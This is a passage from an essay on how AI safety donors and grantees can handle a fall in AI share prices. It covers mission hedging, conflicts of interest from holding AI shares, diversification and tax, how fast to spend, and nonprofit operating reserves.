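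A crash might also slow AI development and give researchers more time. Todd thought a 50% fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, though he didn't think it would much change how many resources safety work should get.

A delay that long could outweigh the lost money. Suppose very powerful AI were five years away and safety groups had $1.95bn a year, or $9.75bn in total. If a crash cut their funding by 22% but delayed the technology by two years, they would have about $10.6bn to spend before it arrived. The delay would need to be about 17 months for them to break even. (This counts only money, and some research takes a fixed number of years however much is spent on it.)

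The fall in autumn 2026 probably didn't cause anything like that delay. Some causes of the fall could slow AI, such as tighter credit and voters' support for data-centre moratoriums in the midterm elections. Others, such as the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, had little to do with the technology. Bomey reports that Nvidia had just raised its revenue forecast for 2027 because demand for its chips was strong.

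## Whether safety donors should hold or sell AI shares

A donor who sells AI shares before a crash avoids the loss, but there is a serious argument for keeping them or even buying more. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise just as safety research becomes more urgent. If AI stalls, the donor will be poorer, but the money will matter less. This strategy, called mission hedging, is to hold assets that gain value when a donor's money does the most good.

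### The argument for mission hedging

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran gave the first formal model of the strategy in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). In her model, a foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking, invests its endowment. An unpredictable event then changes both the number of smokers and the price of tobacco shares, and the foundation spends whatever it has on its cause. If its advertising campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit, it helps 100,000 people when there are 10m smokers and 200,000 when there are 20m. The same money therefore does twice as much good in the second case, when tobacco shares have probably risen.

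The strategy suits donors with one main cause. The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) reports that Roth Tran wasn't arguing against divestment in general. A university, for example, has little reason to hedge against climate change with oil shares, because its purpose is education.

Hauke Hillebrandt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, extended the idea to AI and other causes in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*. In his climate change example, a $1m endowment earns $50,000 in ordinary investments whether the world warms by 1°C or 4°C. In fossil fuel shares, it earns $10,000 at 1°C and $60,000 at 4°C. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the fossil fuel shares earn 30% less on average. But Hillebrandt assumes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life at 1°C and 100 at 4°C, so earnings from the shares buy 3,050 healthy years on average, compared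 with 2,750 from the ordinary investments.

That result depends on money being ten times as useful in the hotter future. If it were only twice as useful, the hedge would buy 650 years and the ordinary investments 750. The two strategies do equally well when money is four times as useful.

### How much to hold

A donor should keep moving money into AI shares until a further dollar there does no more expected good than a dollar held elsewhere. In symbols, the best holding satisfies

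E[V × (R_AI − R_other)] = 0

where E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. R_AI and R_other are the returns on AI shares and on the alternative, and V is the good that one extra dollar would do in each future. Roth Tran rewrites the condition as

E[V] × E[R_AI − R_other] + Cov(V, R_AI − R_other) = 0

The covariance, Cov, is positive if AI shares tend to do well when money is most useful. Risk matters because V also depends on how rich the donor is. A donor who held only AI shares would be poor after a crash, so each dollar would then be worth more to them, which lowers the covariance.

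For example, suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares double if progress is fast and halve if it is slow, while cash keeps its value. The benefit from a donor's money grows with its logarithm, so each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. If money is m times as useful under fast progress as under slow progress, the best share of wealth in AI assets is (2m − 1)/(m + 1). (The donor can't borrow or bet against the shares, so the answer has to lie between 0% and 100%.)

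| Usefulness of money under fast progress | Best share in AI assets | Gain if AI shares double | Loss if they halve | Loss if they fall 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as useful | 0% | None | None | None |
| Equally useful | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Twice as useful | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |

For example, if the donor holds 100% of their money in AI shares, it doubles under fast progress. That halves the value of each further dollar, which cancels out the extra urgency, so V is 1. Under slow progress the money halves and V is 2. Moving one more dollar from cash to shares would gain $1 where V is 1, or lose 50 cents where V is 2. The gain and the loss are worth the same, so the move would make no difference.

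When money is equally useful in both futures, the donor holds 50% in AI shares because they return 25% on average, not as a hedge. That average is a very generous assumption. If the shares rose by 60% under fast progress instead of doubling, the average return would be 5%, and the best holdings in the three cases would be 0%, 17% and 78%. A donor who expects AI companies to beat the market has an ordinary reason to buy their shares, whatever cause they support.

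Mission hedging can be hard on grantees. A donor with $1bn and a payout rate of 5% gives $50m a year. If AI shares halved and the rate stayed the same, a donor with 50% in AI would give $37.5m, and one with 100% would give $25m. The donor accepted the risk of that cut in exchange for having more money if AI progressed quickly, but the people whose salaries it pays may not have known about it.

### Whether fast progress makes money more useful

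Nobody has measured m for AI safety. The best reason to think it is above 1 is that fast progress leaves less time for other people to do the same work. If powerful AI is 20 years away, somebody else would probably discover a useful safety technique before it was needed. A donor who pays for the discovery now is more likely to make a difference if powerful AI is three years away.

But Hillebrandt acknowledged that an industry's shares might keep rising after the chance to prevent the harm had passed. The donor also has to sell the shares before safety groups can use the money, and those groups need time to hire people and run experiments. Suppose that, under fast progress, a donor could usefully spend only 20% more than their present wealth before it was too late, so any further gain would be wasted. The best holding of AI shares would then be 20% instead of 100%, even if money were twice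 as useful under fast progress.

Shares can also fall while AI keeps advancing, as Nvidia's did in autumn 2026. A reader of Hillebrandt's essay suggested that a scandal might lower AI companies' share prices and be a sign of worse dangers to come. Hillebrandt replied that scandals unrelated to the industry's ability to build better AI would probably have little effect on prices, and that donors should spread the hedge across several companies. Spreading it wouldn't help much if investors lost confidence in all of them at once.

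The link between AI progress and share prices has historically been weak. In annual data from 2008 to 2021, the correlation between semiconductor shares and progress on AI benchmarks was only about 0.17, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500. The link is probably stronger now, because AI had little effect on most companies' profits before the present boom.

*When to diversify?*, an essay from Jonathan Harris's Total Portfolio Project, which studies how altruists should invest, offers a way to judge whether a weak correlation between share prices and the good a dollar does still makes shares worth holding as a hedge. It multiplies the correlation by the volatility of each. If the correlation is 0.3, and the volatility is 30% for the share price and 15% for the good a dollar does, the hedge is worth as much as an extra return of 1.35% a year. For a donor who cares only about AI risk,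 the essay suggests that holding about 20% in AI shares is plausible, though it warns readers not to take its numbers literally.

Another reader of Hillebrandt's essay thought the benefit of hedging was too small to bother with. In that reader's example, the market returns 0%, 5% or 10%, and a donation becomes 2% more useful for each 5% that the market rises. Hedging then adds less than 0.1% to the good a donor can expect to do. AI shares swing far more widely, which makes hedging more valuable but mistakes more expensive.

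A crash could also create opportunities that need money. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, after the crash of 1929, and the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. An AI crash that hurt ordinary savers might similarly make politicians more willing to regulate AI companies, which would have less to spend on lobbying, though the public might instead lose interest in regulating AI. Donors who had lost half their money would be badly placed to fund a push for regulation. Computing power and labour would also be cheaper, so each remaining dollar would buy more.

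### What other donors hold

A donor also has a reason to avoid AI shares if other donors own them. Safety groups will then have plenty of money when the shares rise and too little when they fall, so an extra dollar will do more good after a crash. *When to diversify?* argues that this effect will probably outweigh the benefit of hedging for most donors in the effective altruism movement, and recommends that they hold investments as unrelated as possible to those of other donors.

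Suppose other donors give 20% more under fast progress and 20% less after a crash. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the field's total funding, these changes alone make a dollar 50% more useful after a crash than under fast progress. A donor who would have set m at 2 should instead use 1.33, which cuts the best holding in the earlier example from 100% to 71%. An m of 1 becomes 0.67, and the best holding falls from 50% to 20%.

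Donors who can sell AI shares have a strong reason to do so, because Anthropic, its founders and its staff have already set aside or promised enormous amounts of the company's stock for charity. If AI booms, a small part of that stock could pay for more safety research than the field can carry out, and another donor's gains would add little. If AI crashes, a donor who has kept money in other assets could save groups that were relying on those gifts. The argument is weaker if almost none of the promised stock goes to safety, which is possible, but many existing safety donors would still own technology shares.

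Founders and employees own AI shares because of where they work, and early investors own them because they took a risk that paid off, so most of the largest holdings didn't begin as hedges. Someone with 90% of their wealth in AI shares would have to sell 78% of them to reach the 20% in Harris's example, before allowing for tax.

One company's shares are also a poor hedge against AI progress. An Anthropic employee could lose a fortune because customers moved to OpenAI, even if AI as a whole was advancing faster than expected. In Roth Tran's model, donors should take on a company's particular risks only when those risks are correlated with the problem they want to solve. Losing customers to a rival with equally powerful models doesn't make safety research less urgent.

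### Conflicts of interest

Owning AI shares could also change what a donor is willing to fund. Suppose a donor holds $10bn of them and is considering a $20m grant to campaign for a law that would lower AI share prices by 10%. If the campaign succeeds, the donor loses $1bn, or 50 times the grant.

Promising to give all the money away doesn't remove this conflict. A sincere donor might still misjudge the campaign, rejecting it for the sake of safety because $1bn would pay for a great deal of safety research. Outsiders would find the bias hard to detect because it would mostly affect grants the donor didn't make. Applicants might also avoid proposing a moratorium on AI development to a donor who would lose billions from it. Disclosing the shares would warn the public about the conflict, but it wouldn't make applicants more willing to propose a moratorium.

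The shares also damage the credibility of good policy work. If a large Anthropic shareholder funds research that recommends strict safety rules, opponents can say the rules are meant to burden Anthropic's smaller competitors. If it recommends weak rules, they can say it protects the donor's fortune. Researchers would face this suspicion even if the donor never interfered.

Some critics also object that buying the shares helps AI companies grow. This objection is weaker for large listed companies, because most buyers get their shares from another investor, so the company receives nothing. Roth Tran cites a model in which refusing to hold a polluting company's shares would make it clean up only if environmentally minded investors made up at least 20% of the investment in it. The Total Portfolio Project estimates that each dollar invested makes an average listed American company about three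 cents larger, with less effect on the biggest companies. The objection is stronger for new shares in a start-up, because that money can pay directly for research that might not otherwise happen.

Donors can reduce the conflict of interest by giving the shares away early. Once the charity has sold them, the donor has nothing to gain from a higher price. Until then, a donor who still advises the charity on grants has a weaker form of the conflict.

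Independent trustees could manage the shares while other people choose the grants. This works best if the grantmakers don't know what the trustees own, which is difficult when everybody knows where the founder made their money. Trustees who are free to sell and have no financial interest in the company offer more protection than a rule that only keeps the two groups apart.

Anthropic bans political uses of the shares in its Public Benefit Fund. The ban stops the fund from buying favours for the company, but it also stops the fund from using those shares to pay for a campaign for stricter AI laws.

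#### Coefficient Giving's policy

Coefficient Giving has a stricter policy for its own investments. It now donates shares in AI or biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, as soon as it receives them. Manifund dates the policy to 22 October 2026.

The policy removes most of the incentive to favour a company to protect an investment in it. But because any profit goes to mosquito nets, the investments can't serve as a hedge for AI safety. If AI advances quickly and the shares soar, the money will go to preventing malaria just when safety groups may need it most. Coefficient has in effect decided that its independence matters more than the hedge. That seems right for a funder trying to influence policy whose main donors already have plenty of exposure to technology companies.

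The arrangement applies only to these investments and doesn't require Moskovitz and Tuna to sell other technology shares. Coefficient Giving could also still benefit indirectly, because it gives large sums to global health, including malaria prevention. If the donated shares brought the Against Malaria Foundation $300m, Coefficient might give the foundation less and spend the difference elsewhere. It also says it may reconsider who receives the shares. But the arrangement is a big improvement on owning the shares outright, because a staff member would need a long and uncertain chain of reasoning to see a personal or institutional gain from favouring one of the companies.

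The Against Malaria Foundation has raised about $1.14bn to date, so a gift of shares that eventually brought in $300m would equal roughly a quarter of that. Its *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) warns that the shares won't produce cash for some time and that the charity needs ordinary donations as much as before. If the charity planned to buy nets with the expected proceeds, an AI crash could leave it short of money too.

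Staff at a safety funder can also have conflicts of interest, because they may learn about a model or a security problem before the public does. Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade on such information or to trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but they may own index funds, which include some AI companies.

### Ways to diversify and their costs

Selling everything immediately is the simplest and most effective protection for donors who can do it. Many prefer to sell in stages because they are afraid of choosing a bad day. Suppose a donor sells one eighth of a holding every three months, and the price halves after the fourth sale. The donor ends up with 75% of the original value, compared with 50% from keeping everything and 100% from selling it all at the start. A fixed schedule also prevents the donor from putting off each sale in the hope of a better price.

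American insiders usually sell under a plan they set up in advance, when they have no important information that the public lacks. Directors and senior officers must then wait at least 90 days before the first sale, so if they make a plan only after bad news has reached the market, they can't sell under it until months later. Founders may have another reason to delay, because selling can reduce their votes and alarm other shareholders.

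Individuals generally pay more tax than charities when they sell shares. An American whose shares cost almost nothing can owe 23.8% of the sale price in federal tax, and a Californian can owe up to another 13.3% in state tax. A Californian in the top bracket who sold $100m of such shares would keep about $63m. If they gave the shares to a public charity instead, the charity could sell them and keep the full $100m. It therefore makes sense for donors to give shares early if they have already decided to donate them, but tax is an obstacle to diversifying the rest.

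A private foundation pays only 1.39% tax on its investment gains, so it has little tax reason to keep most of its wealth in one company. The rate was at most 2% when the Packard Foundation kept its Hewlett-Packard shares through the technology crash.

#### Options

A donor who doesn't want to sell can limit the loss by buying put options. If a share costs $120, its implied volatility is 60% and interest rates are 5%, the Black–Scholes formula values a one-year right to sell it for $90 at about $10.60. The donor would pay nearly 9% of the share's value for a year of protection against losses beyond 25%.

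With a collar, the owner pays for that protection by giving up some of the possible gain. They buy the put and sell a call option, which gives someone else the right to buy the share at a set, higher price. On the same assumptions, selling a call with that price set at about $205 would cover the cost of the put. The owner could then still sell the share for $90 if it fell to $60, but would have to sell it for $205 if it rose to $240. Protection against a crash usually costs more than the formula suggests, so the owner would probably have to accept a ceiling below $205.

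A collar suits a donor who mainly wants to keep grants steady, but it suits a mission hedger less well because it limits gains when AI shares rise most. US tax law can treat a very tight collar as a sale, which brings forward the tax the owner was trying to postpone. Many companies also forbid employees to hedge company shares.

#### Lock-ups and private shares

Lock-up agreements generally forbid hedging as well as selling, so most Anthropic employees can't use a collar to protect their gains before spring 2027. They can avoid adding to their risk by not borrowing against the shares and not promising a charity a fixed sum in dollars. An employee could instead promise 1,000 shares, for example, so the charity knows its gift will rise and fall with the share price.

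Shares in private companies are even harder to sell. The company may have to approve the buyer or have the right to buy the shares itself. Some companies organise occasional sales for employees, but they can limit how much each person sells and cancel a sale if investors lose interest. A buyer who can't easily resell the shares will also want a discount. At a 20% discount, $10m of shares brings in $8m before tax, which could still be a good deal for a donor whose whole fortune depends on the company.

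A holder who cannot sell could bet against a listed company such as Nvidia, hoping that its shares would fall when the holder's own shares did. This is a risky substitute for selling, because Nvidia and Anthropic have already moved in opposite directions on some days. If Nvidia rose while the holder's own company failed, the holder would lose money on both.

Donors who are free to trade could instead diversify on behalf of those who aren't. Suppose a group of safety donors has $40bn, half of it in Anthropic shares that their owners can't yet sell. The other $20bn is in index funds, with a quarter of that in AI companies. The group then has 62.5% of its wealth in AI. If the donors with index funds moved the AI part into other assets, the figure would fall to 50%. That is still far more than the 20% in Harris's example, but $5bn more would be outside the AI market, and nobody would have to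 break a lock-up.

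## How fast to spend, and how grantees can prepare

Spending is another way to get money out of the AI market before a crash. A donor with $100m of AI shares who gives away 5% of what is left each year will have paid for about $14m of research after three years of flat prices. If the shares then halve in value, the donor loses $43m. If the donor gives away 25% a year instead, they will have paid for $58m of research and will lose $21m.

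But a donor whose only worry is a crash doesn't need to spend quickly, because they could sell the shares and keep the cash. Spending quickly makes sense only if research is worth more now than it will be later.

### The case for waiting

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy, which means investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. He explained his reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). At the American stock market's long-run return of about 7% a year, money doubles roughly every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a century. Later donors will also know more about what works, and today is unlikely to be the moment in history when money can do the most good.

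Trammell's argument relies on other people being impatient. He gives the example of a 100-year lease, which costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright. For the other 10%, a patient buyer gets the use of the land forever after the first century.

One objection to waiting is that doing good may become more expensive faster than the money grows. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* gives the example of global poverty. If poor countries became as rich as America is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5m instead of about $5,000, which would more than cancel out a century of investment growth at 7% a year. AI safety donors could face the same problem within a few years if researchers' pay rises faster than the donors' investments.

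Trammell made an exception for AI. If transformative AI is likely within about a decade, he told Wiblin and colleagues, donors have a "very important and fleeting opportunity" to spend. This holds only if money can reduce the danger. A 1% yearly risk of extinction that nobody could do anything about would be like earning 6% on investments instead of 7%, which hardly affects when to give. If transformative AI is further off, he thought the choice was unclear, partly because advanced AI might give donors better things to buy.

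### Estimates of the best spending rate

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how fast donors should spend. Their model has a single funder with $4bn. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and the rest grows. The more research and influence the field has built up when AGI arrives, the better the chance that things go well. The model averages over the possible arrival dates and finds the spending plan with the best overall chance of a good outcome.

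The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. The OpenAI Foundation now spends less than 1% a year across all causes, which is also below every figure in the table. When the model was published, 2030 was eight years away. A donor who still expects AGI around 2030 has about four years left, and should presumably spend even faster.

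These numbers depend heavily on guesses. The main case assumes that the funder's capital grows by 20% a year at first and more slowly later, without a crash. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI arrives early. Its creator admits that the model is wrong. Because the two models' results differ by a factor of seven, a donor can't rely on either to decide what to do next year, but both support spending faster when AGI is closer.

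Even a donor who wants to spend quickly should keep some money in reserve. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder that gets six months' warning of AGI and spends 10% of its money in that time does 36% better than one that gets no warning. The funder has to be able to spend the reserve within weeks, which rules out shares under a lock-up.

### Giving before Anthropic's donors do

The donations expected from Anthropic's staff give smaller donors another reason to give soon. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines a charity that will get $1m from other people this year and $10m next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or give half each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's budget this year but only 1% next year, so it does more good now.

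Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail or that its employees might prefer other causes. The advice holds even with a fair amount of this doubt. Suppose that each doubling of the charity's budget does the same amount of good, and that if the $10m never comes, other people give only $500,000 next year because of a slump. Giving everything now is still better if the $10m has more than about a 55% chance of arriving.

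Anthropic has since gone public, so a group that its researchers already admire may well have a better than 55% chance of getting their money. If the group is obscure, the donor should probably hold back some of the funding.

### What funders did in 2026

The field's largest donors have decided to spend faster. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate", a pace that would eventually use up their fortune. She regretted waiting for more research before funding work on lead poisoning, because the harm to children in the meantime was permanent.

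In a March letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger described Good Ventures as eager to give faster. The letter also said Coefficient was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028 and planned to hire about 70 people in 2026.

Coefficient explained its reasoning most fully in July, when it increased its global health giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it now expects much more money from Good Ventures and other donors, so it is giving more today, while good projects still lack funding. It halved its bar for global health grants, but called the increase a one-off surge and warned that the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive.

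Under this plan, present spending depends on forecasts of future wealth. If AI shares crashed, Coefficient would have reason to cut spending before it had lost much of the money it holds today, because it would expect less money in the future.

Some smaller funds closed during the same boom. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017, stepped back because they thought their other work was more valuable and found their most unusual grants legally awkward to make. They also thought other funders now supported much of the same work. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8m of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9m will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

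Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too. The Transformative AI Fund started with only about $1m, according to EA Funds, so it would have little money in reserve if a slump came before it found more donors.

### Who can use the money

Funders that spend quickly still have to find useful work to fund. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work, even though a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In May 2026, it told potential applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and that if it hired one fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

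One reader, who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe and named five organisations that could each use another $10m. Coefficient replied that good groups can lack money for several reasons: some are looking for other funders, some have plans that fall below its standard, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to look at them. Only the last reason reflects a shortage of grantmakers, which hiring could fix.

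EA Funds doubted that a lack of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to giving away billions. It thought the field had a greater shortage of people who notice important ideas others have overlooked, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that skill.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a tentative research note, argues that funders should focus more on scenarios in which AI research is fully automated around 2035, while skilled people should work on the most urgent scenarios. Skilled people are in short supply, and if full automation comes around 2027, there will be too little time to train researchers and start organisations that can use tens of billions of dollars. By 2035, donors might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control.

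This is a good argument against trying to spend all of the AI fortunes at once, but a weak one against spending at today's rate. Outside funders expect to give about $1.85bn in 2026, far less than the sums the note discusses, and groups such as Redwood have found ways to use much larger budgets.

The value left after a crash also depends on what the money bought. A finished experiment or a trained researcher is still useful, but a payroll needs new money every month. A donor who expects to be poorer in 2028 could reasonably pay for more computing power and training now, and fewer permanent posts.

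### Keeping promises when shares fall

Funders can protect grantees from a crash without giving more. Suppose a funder promises a safety group $30m in three yearly payments of $10m, and sets aside $30m of AI shares to cover them. It sells $10m of shares for the first payment, and then the price halves. The remaining $20m of shares are now worth $10m, which covers the second payment but not the third. If the funder instead sold all $30m of shares on the day it made the promise, it could cover all three payments and earn 4% interest on the unpaid part.

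| Share price after the first payment | Group receives if the funder keeps shares | Funder has left | Group receives if the funder holds cash | Funder has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $20m | Nothing | $30m | $1.2m |
| Stays level | $30m | Nothing | $30m | $1.2m |
| Doubles | $30m | $20m | $30m | $1.2m |

If the funder keeps the shares, it gets any gain and the group bears any loss. The funder could honour its promise from other assets, but after a crash that would mean selling more shares at low prices. Government bonds that mature on the payment dates would work just as well as cash, since their price before then wouldn't matter.

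Paying the whole $30m up front protects the group even if the funder changes its mind. It would have helped FTX's unpaid grantees, though they might later have had to give the money back. But the funder can't then easily withdraw support if the project fails or its leaders leave. Setting the money aside and releasing it yearly keeps that option, and seems better for a new organisation. For an established group that the funder trusts, paying up front is simpler.

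Coefficient could afford to protect the large grants of 2026 in this way. If it pays its multi-year grants to Redwood and Epoch AI in equal yearly installments, about $80m will be left to pay after the first ones. Holding that amount in cash would use only about 8% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Averaging, which older foundations use to set their budgets, gives weaker protection because it only delays a cut.

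A funder that plans to stop giving can also leave its grantees with savings. The Kendeda Fund's *Operating reserves for organizational resilience* describes how Diane Ives, one of the fund's advisers, began planning for this in early 2019, five years before the fund was due to close. She concentrated on operating reserves, the money a group keeps for bad times, because she thought effective nonprofits needed healthy finances. Donors who intend to spend down an AI fortune could also help their grantees build reserves.

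### One funder or several

Resolution and FAR.AI, two nonprofits that do technical safety research, have very different funding. Resolution has a single funder, Coefficient, which agreed to give it $108m, plus $52m that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution plans to look for other funders after it has shown some success.

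FAR.AI secured over $30m in funding commitments in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its main supporters were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and said having several funders would help it withstand changes in funding.

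FAR.AI is certainly safer than Resolution if one funder loses interest, but it is less clear whether it is safer in an AI crash. Coefficient's money comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's technology fortune. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor is Tallinn, who holds cryptocurrency and invested early in Anthropic. Much of the Schmidts' wealth comes from Google shares. All three fortunes could shrink at the same time. The AI Safety Fund, which the AI industry set up, seems to be winding down anyway.

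A group might have four funders, each with a 20% chance of dropping it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 625. If a fall in AI shares drives all four decisions, the chance is 1 in 5. Choi found a similar but milder effect among American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. Having several kinds of income made a nonprofit's revenue steadier in normal times, but helped less during the 2008 recession.

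Grantees should therefore sort their income by the source of the donors' wealth, and ask funders whether they have set aside the money for later payments. They may not be able to do much about any exposure they find. Coefficient's staff acknowledge that money from other funders is scarcer than their own, and a group that turned down Coefficient's money to look more diversified would mainly make itself smaller.

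### Reserves and hiring

Nonprofits usually measure reserves in months of spending. A group that spends $1m a month and has saved $6m has six months' reserves, which is how long it could keep running with no income. If it loses a funder that provided 40% of its income, the savings will cover the gap for 15 months.

Growth shortens the time a group's reserves will last, even when nothing goes wrong. If a group doubles its spending without adding to its savings, 12 months of reserves become six. A group growing as fast as FAR.AI planned to would have to double its savings to cover the same number of months.

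Hiring before expected money arrives is sometimes worth the risk, because good researchers may not be available later. A group can work out how much it stands to lose. For example, it might hire ten people in January 2027, at $300,000 a year each, or $250,000 a month in total, expecting gifts from Anthropic's employees in July. If the gifts don't come and the group gives three months' notice in July, it will have spent $2.25m. If it has that much to spare, it can take the risk without endangering its existing staff's jobs. Otherwise it should wait, or ask a current funder to guarantee the $2.25m.

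### Did reserves help in 2008?

Most American nonprofits felt the 2008 financial crisis quickly. In a Listening Post Project survey, 80% reported some financial stress between September 2008 and March 2009, and nearly 40% called it severe or very severe. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Nonprofits Speaking for Themselves* reports that almost half of the groups that answered a survey in Washington, DC had used or lost part of their reserves.

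Calabrese's *Running on Empty* found that many nonprofits kept no operating reserves, and that large ones weren't noticeably better prepared than small ones. One possible reason is that donors judge charities by how much they spend, so saving looks like a failure to use the money.

*Do Operating Reserves Stabilize Spending by Nonprofit Organizations?*, which used data from 1995 to 2011, found that reserves made spending cuts during downturns only slightly smaller. It concluded that six months' reserves, the most that is usually advised, isn't enough for a group that wants to keep all of its spending on trend. Managers also seemed to value spending now more than saving for later, so some may not have built up enough reserves. Some may also have been reluctant to use the reserves they had.

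In *What Helped Nonprofits Weather the Great Recession?*, Lin and Wang (2015) studied human services and community groups in New Jersey. Groups that had been running larger surpluses and had more assets relative to their debts were better able to keep up their spending. Extra fundraising generally helped only those that already had strong relationships with outside funders. This suggests that AI safety groups should build savings and relationships with funders before a crash, because a burst of applications afterwards may achieve little.

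Reserves also have to be in assets that are unlikely to fall when donations do. Researchers at NC State University and the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay found that nonprofits that relied on investment income were often less resilient in downturns. If a safety group kept its reserves in technology shares, a fall in the AI market would shrink those reserves just when its donors were cutting back.

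The reserve a group needs depends on how bad a slump it wants to survive without cuts. If its income halved for three years, it would need 18 months' spending. If its income fell by 22% for two years, it would need about five months' spending. A 22% fall was the largest loss in the earlier stress test for a halving of AI assets.

Even a five-month reserve is expensive when the work is urgent. If groups that together spend $1.85bn a year all held one, about $800m would sit in bank accounts instead of paying for research. Funders could hold a smaller shared reserve if groups ran short of money at different times, but in an AI crash many of them would need it at once. It would be cheaper for each group to save just enough to adjust gradually. With three months' spending in the bank, a group that loses 22% of its income has more than a year to find new money or shrink.
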